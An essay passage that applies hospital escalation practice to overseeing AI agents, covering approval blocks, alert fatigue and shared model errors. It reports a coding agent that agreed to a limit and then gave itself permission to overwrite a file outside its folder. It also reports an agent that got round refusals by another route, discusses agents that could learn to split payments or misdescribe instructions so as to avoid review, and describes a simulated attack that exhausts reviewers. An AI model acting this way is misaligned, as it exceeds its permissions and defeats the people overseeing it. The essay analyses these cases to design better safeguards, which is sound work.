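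*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a user's account of a coding agent restricted to one folder. The user told it to propose a change to a file outside that folder rather than edit the file itself. The agent replied "ok", gave itself permission to edit the file and overwrote it. One user's account can't show how common this is, but an escalation rule that relied on the agent's description of what it was doing would have failed here.

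A company can avoid much of this problem by scoring what its software can check independently. In the office example, software can look up whether a recipient is new, how large a payment is and whether a backup exists. Only the row for unclear instructions needs judgement, and a second model could provide that.

A complete log can still be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which a request for approval showed a command but not what it would do. One short, routine-looking command ran a script that could have contained anything. Roitman warns that software that checks an agent's outgoing calls can't detect the agent's reasoning, what it reads from memory or what it does inside an isolated program. The company therefore needs to record both commands and their effects, such as which files changed.

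### An agent may adapt to the rule

Giving a point for a pulse of 91 but not 90 has no effect on the pulse itself. But an agent might learn to avoid triggering the rules for consulting people if its developers trained it to finish tasks with few interruptions. It could split a £1,200 payment into two of £600, which is why the office limit covers a whole week. It could also describe an ambiguous instruction as clear. The agent could do either without intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded.

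Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen through approvals. A tired person accepts a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Further training then produces more confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the person checks even less. This loop is plausible, but they don't measure it. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving approvals and the number of questions out of the training reward, or by auditing a sample of approvals before training on them.

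Hospital staff also adapt to rules. For example, doctors may have altered calling criteria to avoid calls. But changing the chart doesn't change the patient's blood pressure, so another person can measure it again. With an agent, training can change the behaviour that the rule measures.

Unlike hospital staff responding to an illness, an agent may also have to deal with a deliberate attacker. Turan simulated someone who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These numbers are only illustrative, because the simulation relies on an assumption about how quickly a reviewer tires. But asking too often is more dangerous when someone can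 deliberately trigger the questions.

### Copies of one model can miss the same case

If one nurse misses a problem, a colleague with different experience may notice it on the next shift. A company that runs ten copies of one model has less of this protection, because the copies were trained on the same data and may miss the same problems.

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that sorts readings from patients' home monitors, gives some idea of how alike the copies can be. The researchers ran the agent five times on each of 100 readings, and all five runs gave the same urgency level for 83 of them. They are affiliated with the company that developed the agent, and they present this as evidence of reliability. In a separate comparison with clinicians, the agent missed 12 of 104 readings that needed action within a day. If five runs missed such readings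 independently at that rate, all five would miss the same one about once in 50,000. If they always missed the same ones, all five would miss about one in nine. The high agreement suggests that the true figure is much nearer one in nine, though the study didn't measure shared mistakes.

This weakens designs that use several agents as a safeguard. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system for healthcare questions, a case goes up to the next tier if any one agent flags it. That rule catches more cases only if the agents sometimes disagree. The next tier can also reject the case and send it back with feedback, as a doctor may decline to come. If that tier runs on the same model, it may reject the case for the same mistaken reason. A fixed limit on payments or a check by a different model should be more independent.

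Hospitals also have shared failures, because a remote nurse and a ward nurse depend on the same recorded vital signs. Once a developer finds a fault in a model, one correction can reach every copy, whereas a hospital has to retrain its nurses one by one.

### Software can make the agent wait

An agent's biggest advantage over the ward is probably that it can stop while it waits for an answer, whereas a patient's illness continues while a nurse waits for a doctor. Ward staff often miss a required call, but the office agent can't skip the question if its payments go through software that blocks anything over £1,000 until the principal replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms as converging on this approach, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person has made an explicit,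 recorded decision.

The block has to cover every way of achieving the result. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another method. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If the office agent can't pay a supplier from the company's account, it shouldn't be able to pay with a card saved on the supplier's website.

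People may also get around the block. Some prescribing software uses a "hard stop" that prevents a clinician from continuing, which makes it a closer hospital comparison than an early warning score. *SimClinician* (2025) notes that hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds, while "soft stops" ask only for an extra click or a brief reason. Users of AI agents can avoid the block by letting the agent act without asking, as they had in 80 of the 290 reports about files.

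Waiting can also cause problems, because a bill may be due while the principal is on a plane. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. In its example, a customer with two orders asks to cancel one without saying which. A default can make sense there if the company can easily reinstate an order. For the chairs, the only safe default is not to pay. An urgent question should go to a second person, as an unanswered call on a ward should.

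### What AI researchers have taken from hospitals

Even a perfect block only sends a question to someone, who still has to read it carefully. Writers on AI have used this part of the comparison most. According to ppb1701's blog post *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security compares people who watch agents to an emergency department nurse who answers every alarm on her first day but no longer does after weeks of false ones. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make a related argument about AI in healthcare, that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard.

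Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 2017 study of alert fatigue by Ancker and colleagues to suggest tracking whether a person disagrees with an agent less often as time passes or the work gets more complex. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, enforcing breaks and sharing long tasks between people. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

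They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user only evaluates a result, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have adapted.

The nurse who stops answering alarms is also a simplification. In the alarm studies, staff still responded quickly to the most serious alarms, which they could do because monitors grade their alarms and nurses know their patients. An agent's requests often look alike. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the action can be undone, which would help the principal treat deleting the contracts differently from changing a calendar.

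Turan uses a simulation to argue that asking a person more questions can make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then gets steadily worse until he catches only one in five. Sending him 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, and sending him all of them let 57% through. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one could take a break or continue the next day.

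Others have borrowed from the way hospitals supervise junior doctors. *AI-PACE* (2026), a framework for teaching doctors about AI, reports a proposal by Gin and colleagues to assess AI tools the way educators assess trainees before trusting them with a task. But *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) cautions that clinical supervision varies widely, and that it differs from checking quality because it is also meant to develop trainees' skills.

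The office company could follow Worcester's maternity policy and let its agent do certain tasks unsupervised after a record of good work, such as 200 correct payments to known suppliers. Unlike a registrar who has proved competent at breech births, though, the agent may change overnight if the company replaces its model. Liu and colleagues found that a newer model can be worse at holding back, so the agent would have to earn its permissions again after each change of model.
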